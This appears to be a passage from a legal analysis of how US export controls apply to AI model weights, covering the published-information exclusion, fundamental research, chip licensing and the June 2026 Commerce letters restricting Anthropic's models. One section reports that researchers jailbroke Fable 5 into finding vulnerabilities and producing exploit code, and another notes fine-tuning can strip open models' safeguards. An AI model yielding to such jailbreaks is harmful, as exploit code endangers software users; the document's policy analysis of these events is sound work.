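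The history of 4E091 is some evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not think the older entries covered general-purpose models. In 2025 BIS justified the new entry partly by the danger that models would help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If 1E001 and 4E001.c had already required a licence for such models, BIS would have had less need for another entry. The evidence is not conclusive, since control lists often overlap, and the new entry also brought in worldwide licensing and a foreign direct product rule.

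### Neural computers and the holding category

ECCN 4A004 does not cover model weights, because it controls "neural computers" and a weight file is not a device. The EAR define neural computers as computational devices designed or modified to mimic the behaviour of a neuron or a collection of neurons, such as hardware that can itself change the strength and number of connections between its components in response to earlier data. This definition describes unusual experimental chips and excludes ordinary graphics processors, which only do the arithmetic of a neural network.

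Model weights prepared to run on a neural computer would probably not count as technology for its "use". The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS requires technology to cover all six. Weights don't help with repair, even if they may help with operation.

The EAR also have a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Its codes follow the pattern 0Y521, where Y stands for the product group, so software is 0D521. BIS can place an item there if it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. Exporting the item then requires a licence for every destination except Canada.

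BIS used this category for a kind of AI software in January 2020. The entry covers software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model used for images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data automatically. The software must give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, normalise the samples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and use the trained network to find similar objects.

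A weight file has no graphical interface, so it does not meet the first of these conditions, even if the model can describe a satellite photograph. The entry may also have lapsed. An item in the holding category becomes EAR99 after a year unless BIS extends the classification or moves the item elsewhere. Two ordinary extensions could have kept the 2020 entry in force until January 2023. Any longer extension requires the Under Secretary to find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

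The category matters more for how BIS could use it. ECRA exempts the bureau from the usual notice-and-comment requirements for new rules, so it could add an entry for model weights at short notice. It would still have to address section 734.7 if it wanted the entry to cover weights that were already public.

### The US Munitions List

The State Department controls military items separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Items on the ITAR's US Munitions List fall outside the EAR. The list covers weapons, military equipment and "technical data", which includes information required to design, produce or operate those items and software directly related to them.

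A general-purpose model is not directly related to any particular weapon, and the ITAR's definition of "specially designed" has a release for general-purpose software much like the one in the EAR. That would not change if an army used the model for planning. But a model trained for a listed system could be covered. For example, the Munitions List includes flight control systems that let drones fly as a swarm, and the weights of a network trained to coordinate such a swarm could well be technical data or software related to those systems. Even a very small model could be covered, because the number of operations used in training would be irrelevant.

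Like the EAR, the Munitions List has a provision for unlisted items. Category XXI allows the State Department to add an article until it can amend the appropriate category. In theory, the department could use Category XXI for a model that it considered to have critical military value. That would be a large step for a product with millions of civilian users, and developers would have good reason to challenge it.

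### Conditions on chips

No list entry covers weights directly, so the government can now use the list mostly to control the chips that developers need. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because a company needs a large number of them to train a large model and cannot download them.

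Under one of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions, a buyer of advanced chips had to certify that it would not rent companies from outside the favoured countries enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. BIS removed both the exception and the 4E091 entry in November 2026.

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licence applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Under a rule issued that month, it considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must show that US customers will not face shortages and that shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to US customers. It must also name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The receiving facility must check its customers and limit their access to computing power, including for training and running AI models.

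These conditions affect weights only indirectly. They help determine who can train a model on the chips, and a company that breaks its promises could lose access to more chips. But the conditions in the rule's preamble do not mention model weights or stop an authorised user from training a model and publishing it. BIS can add conditions to an individual licence, so it could ask a buyer to promise not to release weights. Such a promise would restrict only the companies that needed the licence.

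The November 2026 rule on chips for foreign data centres may reach further. It requires a licence if a centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, "to or for" companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is a small number for AI training. They would need about thirty years to complete the California laboratory's training run at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

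The word "for" creates the difficulty for open-weight developers. Holland & Knight quote the preamble as extending the licence requirement to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's current term for AI, and D:5 is the group of arms-embargoed countries. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day similarly reads the rule as requiring a licence when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for companies in those countries.

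Suppose a French company rents several thousand advanced chips in Norway, trains a model and puts the weights online. Chinese companies will certainly download them. If that counts as "providing" the model to those companies, anyone who knows of the plan and supplies chips to the Norwegian data centre needs a licence. The general exclusion for published material would not obviously help, because the licence is for the chips, which are not published material.

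This reading is probably too broad. The regulation applies only when computing power is provided "to or for" a company in one of the listed countries, and a developer who publishes a model for everyone is not naturally doing so for any one of them. The reading would also make data centres answerable for every open-weight release, which is a very large change to make through a phrase in a preamble. It could be challenged because, as WilmerHale note, BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and Congress has not passed it. But a cautious chip supplier may not wait for a court to decide, and could start asking data centres whether their customers plan to release their weights. The California laboratory avoids the problem if it trains its model in the United States, because the requirement applies to chips that leave the country or are already abroad.

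## The exclusion for published information

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes published information and software from the regulations, even if the control list covers them. The California laboratory's release almost certainly qualifies. A release with a stricter licence or a vetted list of recipients may not, and the weights of most models are subject to the EAR until the developer publishes them. Because the exclusion is itself a regulation, BIS could narrow it for weights, as it already has for encryption software and files used to make guns.

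### How the California release qualifies

As of August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* requires "published" material to be unclassified technology or software that has "been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Holland & Knight list no change to this definition among the significant changes in BIS's November rule.

"Unclassified" refers to government secrecy, so a private laboratory that has used no government secrets easily meets this requirement. The weights also count as technology or software on the most likely readings of those terms, and only a ruling that they are a commodity would put them outside the exclusion. Publishing them on a public repository closely fits one of the regulation's examples of making material available, "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public".

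The licence determines whether there are restrictions on further dissemination. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes the weights on to include a copy of the licence and keep certain notices, but it does not limit who may receive them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models carry permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or the similar MIT licence.

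A laboratory unsure whether its model is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the answer may be of limited use. Under section 734.3(d), neither a BIS classification nor a BIS advisory opinion counts as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

### Licences that restrict use or redistribution

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that leading releases still rely on custom "community" or "open-weight" licences, and that developers have not agreed whether standard open-source licences can govern weights.

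A ban on certain uses should not defeat the exclusion by itself, because section 734.7 concerns restrictions on dissemination. Someone who may not use a model to design weapons can still give a copy to anyone. Licences with use bans often require recipients to pass on the same terms with each copy, which is a kind of condition on dissemination. But the GNU General Public Licence, a common licence for open-source software, also requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same licence and share the source code. If a condition like that were enough, a great deal of open-source software would be subject to the EAR, and software companies do not treat it that way.

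Limits on particular users are harder to assess. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. If they need the agreement only to sell access to the model, and may still copy the file and pass it on without one, the licence restricts use rather than dissemination. A licence that forbade recipients from giving copies to people in certain countries would restrict dissemination directly.

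A model whose licence bans all redistribution seems not to qualify as published. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) reports Microsoft's view that a model "must be freely and publicly available without limitation on distribution" to count as published. If "freely" means without charge, it overstates the requirement, since the examples in section 734.7 include material that people purchase. The rest is close to the regulation's wording. WilmerHale similarly advised in 2025 that whether open-weight models escaped the control on weights would depend on their licence terms.

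But the examples in section 734.7 also suggest that ordinary copyright restrictions do not defeat the exclusion. They include subscriptions and public libraries, and most of what a library holds is under copyright, so readers may not print and distribute copies. If those restrictions defeated the exclusion, the library example would cover very little. The drafters more likely meant restrictions on sharing the information itself, such as a confidentiality agreement. Copyright still lets a journal's readers tell colleagues what an article says.

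The distinction between sharing information and copying the document that contains it is much less helpful for weights, because the only practical way to share two trillion numbers is to copy the file. A ban on redistribution is therefore a real legal risk for a laboratory, even if everyone can still download the file from the original page.

### Whether the licence terms bind anyone

These restrictions may have little legal force. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect weights, because copyright requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights. Even if a court found a human author, the weights are probably functional, and copyright does not protect functional things. No court has settled whether copyright protects weights.

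Copyright makes open licences easier to enforce. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated terms in an open-source licence as conditions on the permission to copy, so someone who broke them could be liable for infringement. Without copyright, a developer mainly has a contract with whoever accepted the terms. If Ana downloads weights under a licence that bans redistribution and gives Ben a copy, the developer might sue Ana for breach of contract, but Ben never agreed to the terms. Ana may also avoid liability if the terms were easy to miss. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another appeals court refused to hold users to terms they could see only by scrolling past the download button.

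A developer could argue that an unenforceable restriction does not count as a restriction, so its weights are published despite the licence. But the contract may still bind the first recipient, and BIS would probably go by the terms on which the developer offered the file. It would also be awkward for a developer to ask BIS to ignore the developer's own licence. The argument is stronger for Ben, or for a website that hosts his copy, because neither accepted any restriction.

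The California laboratory does not have this problem. If copyright does not protect its weights, recipients can share them even without Apache 2.0's permission.

### Gated downloads and releases to researchers

Some developers require users to fill out a form before downloading. If the form asks only for a name and an email address and everyone who completes it gets access, the arrangement resembles another of the regulation's examples, a subscription "available without restriction to any individual who desires to obtain or purchase" the material. The file is no longer available to any individual who wants it if the developer reads each request and refuses some.

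A laboratory that blocks downloads from Iran and Cuba as a precaution against violating sanctions may weaken its claim to the exclusion, because BIS could argue that the weights are not available to the public without restriction. That argument is not very strong, since a library that serves the public in one city is still a public library, and people who download the weights can pass them on.

Section 734.7 also helps a developer that wants outside researchers to test a model before release. It covers submitting a manuscript, a "computer-readable dataset", an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to certain people, including reviewers, conference organisers and researchers conducting fundamental research, if the sender intends the material to become public once accepted for publication or presentation. A weight file is plausibly a computer-readable dataset, so the California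 laboratory could probably send its weights to a university team in Brazil a month before posting them.

The words "if accepted for publication" fit open-weight models poorly, because a developer can post a model without anyone else accepting it. A developer that gives a model to selected researchers without planning to publish it cannot rely on this provision.

### Leaked and stolen weights

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted a copy online, where anyone could download it. Before the leak, the weights were not published, because Meta chose who could have them. Section 734.7 requires that material has been made available to the public, but does not specify who must have done so. Under a literal reading, the weights therefore became published when they leaked.

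On the opposite reading, a leaker cannot lift the developer's restrictions, so the weights remain subject to the EAR. This reading prevents a thief from ending the controls on a model by posting it. But it would also require anyone who found a file on a public website to investigate where it came from before emailing it abroad.

BIS's 2025 rule stressed that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, but its discussion of that danger did not explain how the exclusion would apply once a thief had posted them. The literal reading seems better as applied to later recipients, who accepted no restriction. Even under that reading, a thief who sends the weights abroad before posting them exports an unpublished item, which the exclusion does not cover.

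### Fundamental research before a release

Section 734.8 excludes from the EAR technology and software that arise during or result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exclusion can cover weights that are still on the laboratory's private servers. If it applies, giving an Indian engineer in California access to the weights or sending a copy to a colleague in Brussels is not an export subject to the EAR.

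Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field normally publish and share widely. It does not qualify if the researchers have agreed to limit publication to protect proprietary information or national security. The California laboratory has a good case if it trained the model in order to publish it, recorded that plan at the time and accepted no funding that limits publication. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a scientific journal ever accepts it.

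A company that keeps most of its models secret and decides late in development to release one has a weaker case for the exclusion, because companies in its position do not ordinarily publish such results. Limits on access are also a problem. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research*, a compliance page for university staff, advises that the exclusion does not cover software if its provider has restricted access to it. The page has no legal authority, but it shows how cautiously some institutions apply the rule.

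A laboratory can also lose the exclusion by changing its plans. Under a note to section 734.8, results become subject to the EAR once the researchers or their institution decide to keep them restricted or proprietary. If a laboratory trains a raw model and then a safer version, and plans to release only the safer one, the raw weights do not qualify because nobody intends to publish them. If the safer version's release depends on passing certain tests, the exclusion probably applies to it until the laboratory decides against release, because until then the researchers are "free to publish", as the regulation requires.

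Researchers who voluntarily submit their work for government review can keep the exclusion if they then release the work in line with the outcome. This became more relevant in June 2026, when an executive order created a way for AI companies to work with the government voluntarily before deploying frontier models, according to Mayer Brown. A laboratory should not lose the exclusion just by showing a model to officials. It probably would lose it by agreeing to keep the weights from foreigners, since it would then have accepted a restriction for national security reasons. The weights could qualify again once the restriction ended.

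### Whether the upload itself needs a licence

Weights that are not the result of fundamental research are generally subject to the EAR until the developer publishes them. The exclusion used to extend to material that had not yet been published. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, reproduces an exclusion for items that "are already published or will be published". The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) also contained official answers to questions about technology that "has been or will be published". The current definition dates from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It requires the material to be public already, with a few exceptions such as submissions to reviewers.

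Publishing weights from an American server still seems to need no licence. The upload is not an export, and by the time anyone downloads the weights they are available to the public and therefore outside the EAR.

The order of events can matter, however. If the repository copies the unpublished file to its servers in Frankfurt so that European users can download it quickly after release, that copy is an export of an item subject to the EAR. EAR99 weights need no licence to go to an ordinary customer in Germany, but weights on the control list might. The laboratory can avoid the problem by making the file public in the United States first.

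The government could argue that the upload and the downloads are one transmission, which the laboratory began knowing that foreigners would receive the file. The encryption rules make this argument harder because they specifically treat posting encryption software as an export and keep it subject to the EAR after publication, while no such provisions exist for weights. The EAR also has no general requirement to get permission before publishing.

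Withdrawing the file later probably does not end the exclusion. Even if the laboratory deletes it after a month, or puts a stricter licence on new downloads, it has already made the original weights available to the public, and people who have copies can continue to share them. BIS has a better chance of restricting the weights if it sends a letter requiring a licence before the upload, while they are still subject to the EAR.

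The State Department has taken a stricter view of military information. The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", but one way for information to get there is unlimited distribution "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency". In June 2015 the department proposed to state explicitly that people must get authorisation before putting controlled technical data into the public domain, and it maintained that this was already the law. On that view, the exclusion protects people who repeat public information but not someone who first publishes it without authorisation.

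BIS did not adopt this position for the EAR. In its proposal to revise the definitions, BIS wrote that both agencies would continue to exclude published or public-domain information. BIS's list of the definitions State amended in 2016 does not include "public domain", so State left its claim about first publication out of that round of changes. The claim could still matter to a laboratory with weights for a military drone swarm, and the laboratory would be wise to seek approval before posting them.

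### The exceptions for encryption and gun files

BIS chose to exclude published material, and ECRA contains no equivalent exclusion. Under section 734.1(c), part 734 describes how far BIS has exercised its legal authority and does not define the limits of that authority. BIS can therefore narrow section 734.7 by amending it, subject to the Constitution and any other applicable statute.

The first exception concerns encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but encryption software stayed under control even when published. The official answers on publication in the 2001 regulations did not apply to such software. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged the encryption rules in court on free-speech grounds.

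Section 734.7(b) still keeps published encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 subject to the EAR unless it meets the criteria in section 742.15(b). In practice, these are now easy to meet. The publisher has to make the source code publicly available and, if the code uses non-standard cryptography, email BIS and the National Security Agency a link or a copy. The publisher does not have to wait for a reply. Until 2021, publishers also had to send this email for standard cryptography.

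A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disc is not automatically excluded. If BIS treated weights the same way, the freedom to print them would be of little use, because a model with a trillion weights would fill two billion pages at 500 numbers a page.

The exception for gun files is stricter. BIS added section 734.7(c) in January 2020, when control over many firearms moved from the State Department to Commerce. It covers software and technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, posted online in an electronic format such as G-code, a language for instructing machine tools. The file must be "ready for insertion" into a machine tool, 3D printer or similar equipment. Anyone who wants to post such a file needs any licence the EAR require, and giving notice is not enough. The Defense Distributed litigation grew out of earlier attempts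 to keep such files offline.

Under the gun-file paragraph, people can still publish a description of how a gun works, or a drawing that someone would have to convert before a machine could use it. BIS singled out files that let a machine do most of the work of making a gun. Weights are similar in that a user needs a computer and a program to run them but does not have to understand the numbers.

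### What a paragraph on weights would need

An equivalent paragraph for weights might read:

> (d) The parameters of an AI model classified under ECCN [new entry] remain subject to the EAR when a person makes them available to the public in a form ready to load and run. Making them available is an export. This paragraph does not apply if (1) the same parameters were lawfully available to the public before [date]; or (2) the person notified BIS at least [30] days in advance and BIS did not object.

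An exception for model weights would have to refer to a control list entry (ECCN), as both existing exceptions do, but the list no longer has an entry for weights. If BIS declared that all published weights remain subject to the EAR, posting even a small speech-recognition model would risk breaking the rules on embargoed countries. BIS would therefore need a new entry with a threshold, based either on the number of operations used in training, which is easier to measure, or on tests of what the model can do.

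The sentence that makes publication an export covers uploads to American servers. Without it, a laboratory could argue that it had exported nothing and that its users were responsible for the downloads.

The first exemption would let people keep sharing models that are already public. It would not help an American repository that wanted to host a Chinese model released after the cut-off date. The copy on the American server would be subject to the EAR because of its location, so the repository might have to notify BIS or apply for a licence. BIS would also have to decide how to treat modified versions. If it ignored them, a developer could change a few weights and claim to have a new model, but if it covered all of them, hobbyists would have to file notices for minor adaptations.

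Without the second exemption, BIS would require a licence for open release, which comes close to a ban. Even with the exemption, the paragraph would be stricter than the encryption rule, because the developer would have to wait and BIS could object.

Either version invites a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies restrictions on open model release as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. A fixed deadline for BIS to object would be a modest first step toward such protections.

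### What stays controllable after release

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The EAR still give BIS some authority over unpublished versions, help from Americans, and the chips used to run or train models.

The exclusion applies only to the weights that the developer posted. If an American company fine-tunes the California model on its own data and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR, usually as EAR99. The laboratory's unreleased models are also subject to the EAR, unless they qualify as fundamental research.

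A private version made in Berlin is probably outside the EAR. The regulations cover foreign technology if controlled American technology makes up more than a certain share of its value, usually 10% or 25% depending on the destination. Published weights are not controlled, so they should not count towards that share. BIS has also removed the foreign direct product rule that could have covered weights trained abroad on American chips.

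Section 734.5 also brings certain activities of US persons under the EAR wherever they take place, including some support for weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military intelligence. An American engineer who helps a Chinese military-intelligence unit adapt the California model would need a licence, even though the model is outside the EAR. The government could argue that publishing the model is also support, since the laboratory may expect such a unit to download it, but the same argument would apply to many textbooks and open-source programs.

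National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that American companies can also risk export violations through the way they interact with a Chinese model. BIS added Z.ai, a Chinese developer, to the Entity List in January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu. Downloading Z.ai's weights does not send anything to China, but if an American engineer emails the company unpublished technical information to help fix a fault in the model, that is an export to a listed company.

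The exclusion may not cover a published model's answers. An article in Just Security points out that frontier models can probably generate technical information controlled under the EAR or the ITAR, whatever the rules on weights. Publishing the weights does not obviously publish every answer the model could give, since the model generates an answer only when someone asks for it. Someone who gets a controlled jet-engine design from an open model and emails it to a person in Shanghai may therefore still need a licence.

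Chips are probably the most important chokepoint. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule treats remote access to computing power as a way around the controls on shipping chips to China. The rule also counts the chips in linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing them between buildings.

This limits large-scale use more than it stops people running a model at all. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it with room to spare, while the rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could therefore run the downloaded model on a small rented cluster abroad without the data centre crossing the threshold. It would need far more computing power to serve millions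 of users or train a comparable model from scratch.

### The case for keeping the exclusion and the case for narrowing it

The exclusion for published material makes the most sense for books and articles, whose readers need some skill to apply what they learn, but a capable model can supply much of that skill. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can bypass the safeguards of open-weight models through fine-tuning, and it looks for options between fully open and fully closed release. Cremean (2026) raises the military concern that adversaries can use AI created in the United States to advance their own power.

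BIS's reasons for leaving open models alone have also weakened. In 2025, it relied partly on the best open models being less powerful than the best closed ones. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, the open model Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, though a single leaderboard is weak evidence of other abilities. BIS had left room to reconsider, citing a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, and noting that the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider whether to act.

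But Kimi K3 is also a good reason to keep the exclusion. A new paragraph in section 734.7 would restrict American laboratories and repositories while leaving Moonshot free to publish from China. An August 2026 article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow Chinese progress and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. Another Just Security article objects that export controls would make developers check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims and to recognise that companies providing access to models are often better placed to act.

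Some critics of a ban still want more regulation. Tech Policy Press published an argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, assessing Anthropic's proposals for open-weight models, similarly recommends that rules focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness. These arguments support safety requirements better than export controls, because an export licence mainly determines who may receive a model, and most of these risks also arise when the user is American.

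Requiring a licence for American models is hard to justify while comparable foreign ones are free to download. It would keep little from foreign governments and would heavily burden American developers. The case for a licence would be much stronger if an American laboratory were about to publish a model far ahead of any foreign one at, for example, designing pathogens. A notice rule like the one for encryption would at least alert the government to such a release, with little burden on developers. But notice is of limited use unless BIS can act before the upload, and its quickest way to do that under the current rules is to send the developer a letter.

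## Licence requirements imposed by letter

An is-informed letter lets BIS require a licence from one company without adding anything to the control list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to restrict two of Anthropic's models for about two and a half weeks, and lawyers doubt that the law allowed all of it. Most of their doubts concern use of models on Anthropic's servers, so those doubts don't apply to downloaded weights. The timing of the letter matters more for an open release, because a letter could well stop the release before the weights are public but can do very little afterwards.

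### How a letter works

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports based on who might use an item and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets out section 744.22, which deals with the military intelligence services of certain countries. Under paragraph (a), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that one of these services will use the item. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence even without that knowledge. If BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" of such use, or of diversion to it, it may inform a company "individually by specific notice" that "specific exports" need a licence.

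Paragraph (b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR". That includes EAR99 items, which aren't on the Commerce Control List, so BIS can require a licence for an item without listing it first. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) often requires federal agencies to propose a rule and invite comments, but 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts BIS's work under ECRA from that requirement.

Other sections of part 744 give BIS similar powers over military uses and weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce doesn't publish the letters, but it often follows them with public rules. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Nvidia received such a letter as recently as 2025.

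A company that receives a letter under section 744.22 can apply for a licence, but BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. The applicant must also include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use in question. A chip maker with one suspicious customer could do that, but a developer with millions of users, or one planning an open release, would have little to include. Exporting without the licence can be a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

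### The Anthropic letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

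At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. HSF Kramer report that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

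The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, foreign attackers lost very little because of the letter.

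On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, stayed in place.

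The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but sources differ on what that meant for Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Commerce cleared both models at once. In a post the same day, Anthropic also said that the controls on both had ended, but that it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to widen access. A note dated 1 July announces that access to both models "is now restored", without specifying for whom.

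The licence requirement probably ended for both models on 30 June, but Anthropic continued to limit access to Mythos 5, which it had never offered to the public, in consultation with the government. Stanciuc reports that in exchange for the end of the requirement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The letter therefore gave the government bargaining power to obtain commitments that no export regulation required.

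### The emerging-technology ground

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, is part of ECRA and directs the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies. It allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". It does not list countries, so it could in principle support a worldwide requirement.

But section 4817(b)(1) covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies jointly identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". The APA exemption doesn't remove this requirement, because it comes from ECRA itself.

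In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process before it restricted the models. Commerce could hardly have followed it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 specifically, because the letter restricting them came only three days after their release. Commerce could argue that it had already identified a broader category that includes them. In November 2018 BIS sought public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but asking whether a technology belongs in the category does not identify it as an emerging technology.

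The statute permits interim controls only on technology that agencies have already identified. The government could argue for a broader reading on the grounds that interim controls exist for emergencies and would be useless if BIS had to wait for public comments. That is a reasonable view of what a statute ought to allow, but the text does not support it.

Section 4817(b)(1) also covers only technology. If a court decided that weights are software, Commerce could not rely on this section for weights, even if it had followed every step.

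### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick's second ground, section 744.22(b), covers any kind of item and requires no earlier identification process. It applies only to the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. It names Russia's GRU among these services.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds it odd that Commerce used this section to restrict every foreign national, and notes that Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. For example, a Canadian programmer who uses Fable 5 to work on legal software would not obviously be helping the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

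The government would probably reply that access to a hosted model is easy to divert. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the letter, points out that users can hide their location with a virtual private network and that an American can forward the model's answers to anyone. It argues from this that the control could not work, but the same facts also suggest that a control limited to the named countries would have been evaded. Mayer Brown, in the Mondaq analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, unprecedented.

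The section's wording favours the critics because it allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", and a requirement covering every transfer to every foreigner in the world hardly seems limited to specific exports.

### Remote use as an export

Both grounds depend on something being exported, but most of Anthropic's customers only sent questions to its servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and 2014 that letting people run software remotely does not export the software. In 2009 it also advised that providers of such services need not ask about their customers' nationality. The 2026 letter in effect required Anthropic to check this.

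BIS also issued an opinion in 2011 about cloud companies' foreign staff. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS concluded that a foreign employee does not receive a deemed export of customers' content just by maintaining the servers, but that access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. On this reasoning, a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the weight files is in a different position from a customer who types in a question.

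BIS can revise its advisory opinions. But Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website when Commerce sent the letter, and that companies had widely relied on them.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce will probably defend the wider reading by pointing to distillation, in which people ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that BIS doesn't treat potential access to technology as a release of it. Distillation might still justify controls on collecting answers in bulk, but it is a weak reason to call each question an export.

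Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS this power. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let BIS extend existing controls to remote use of an item if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill then went to a Senate committee, and WilmerHale noted in November that Congress had not passed it.

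Even the bill's supporters assume that BIS lacks the power. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill as a way to close a "dangerous loophole" in current law. Mayer Brown read the bill as a judgement by legislators that BIS needs more authority. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because only one chamber has voted and legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

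### What changes when people download the weights

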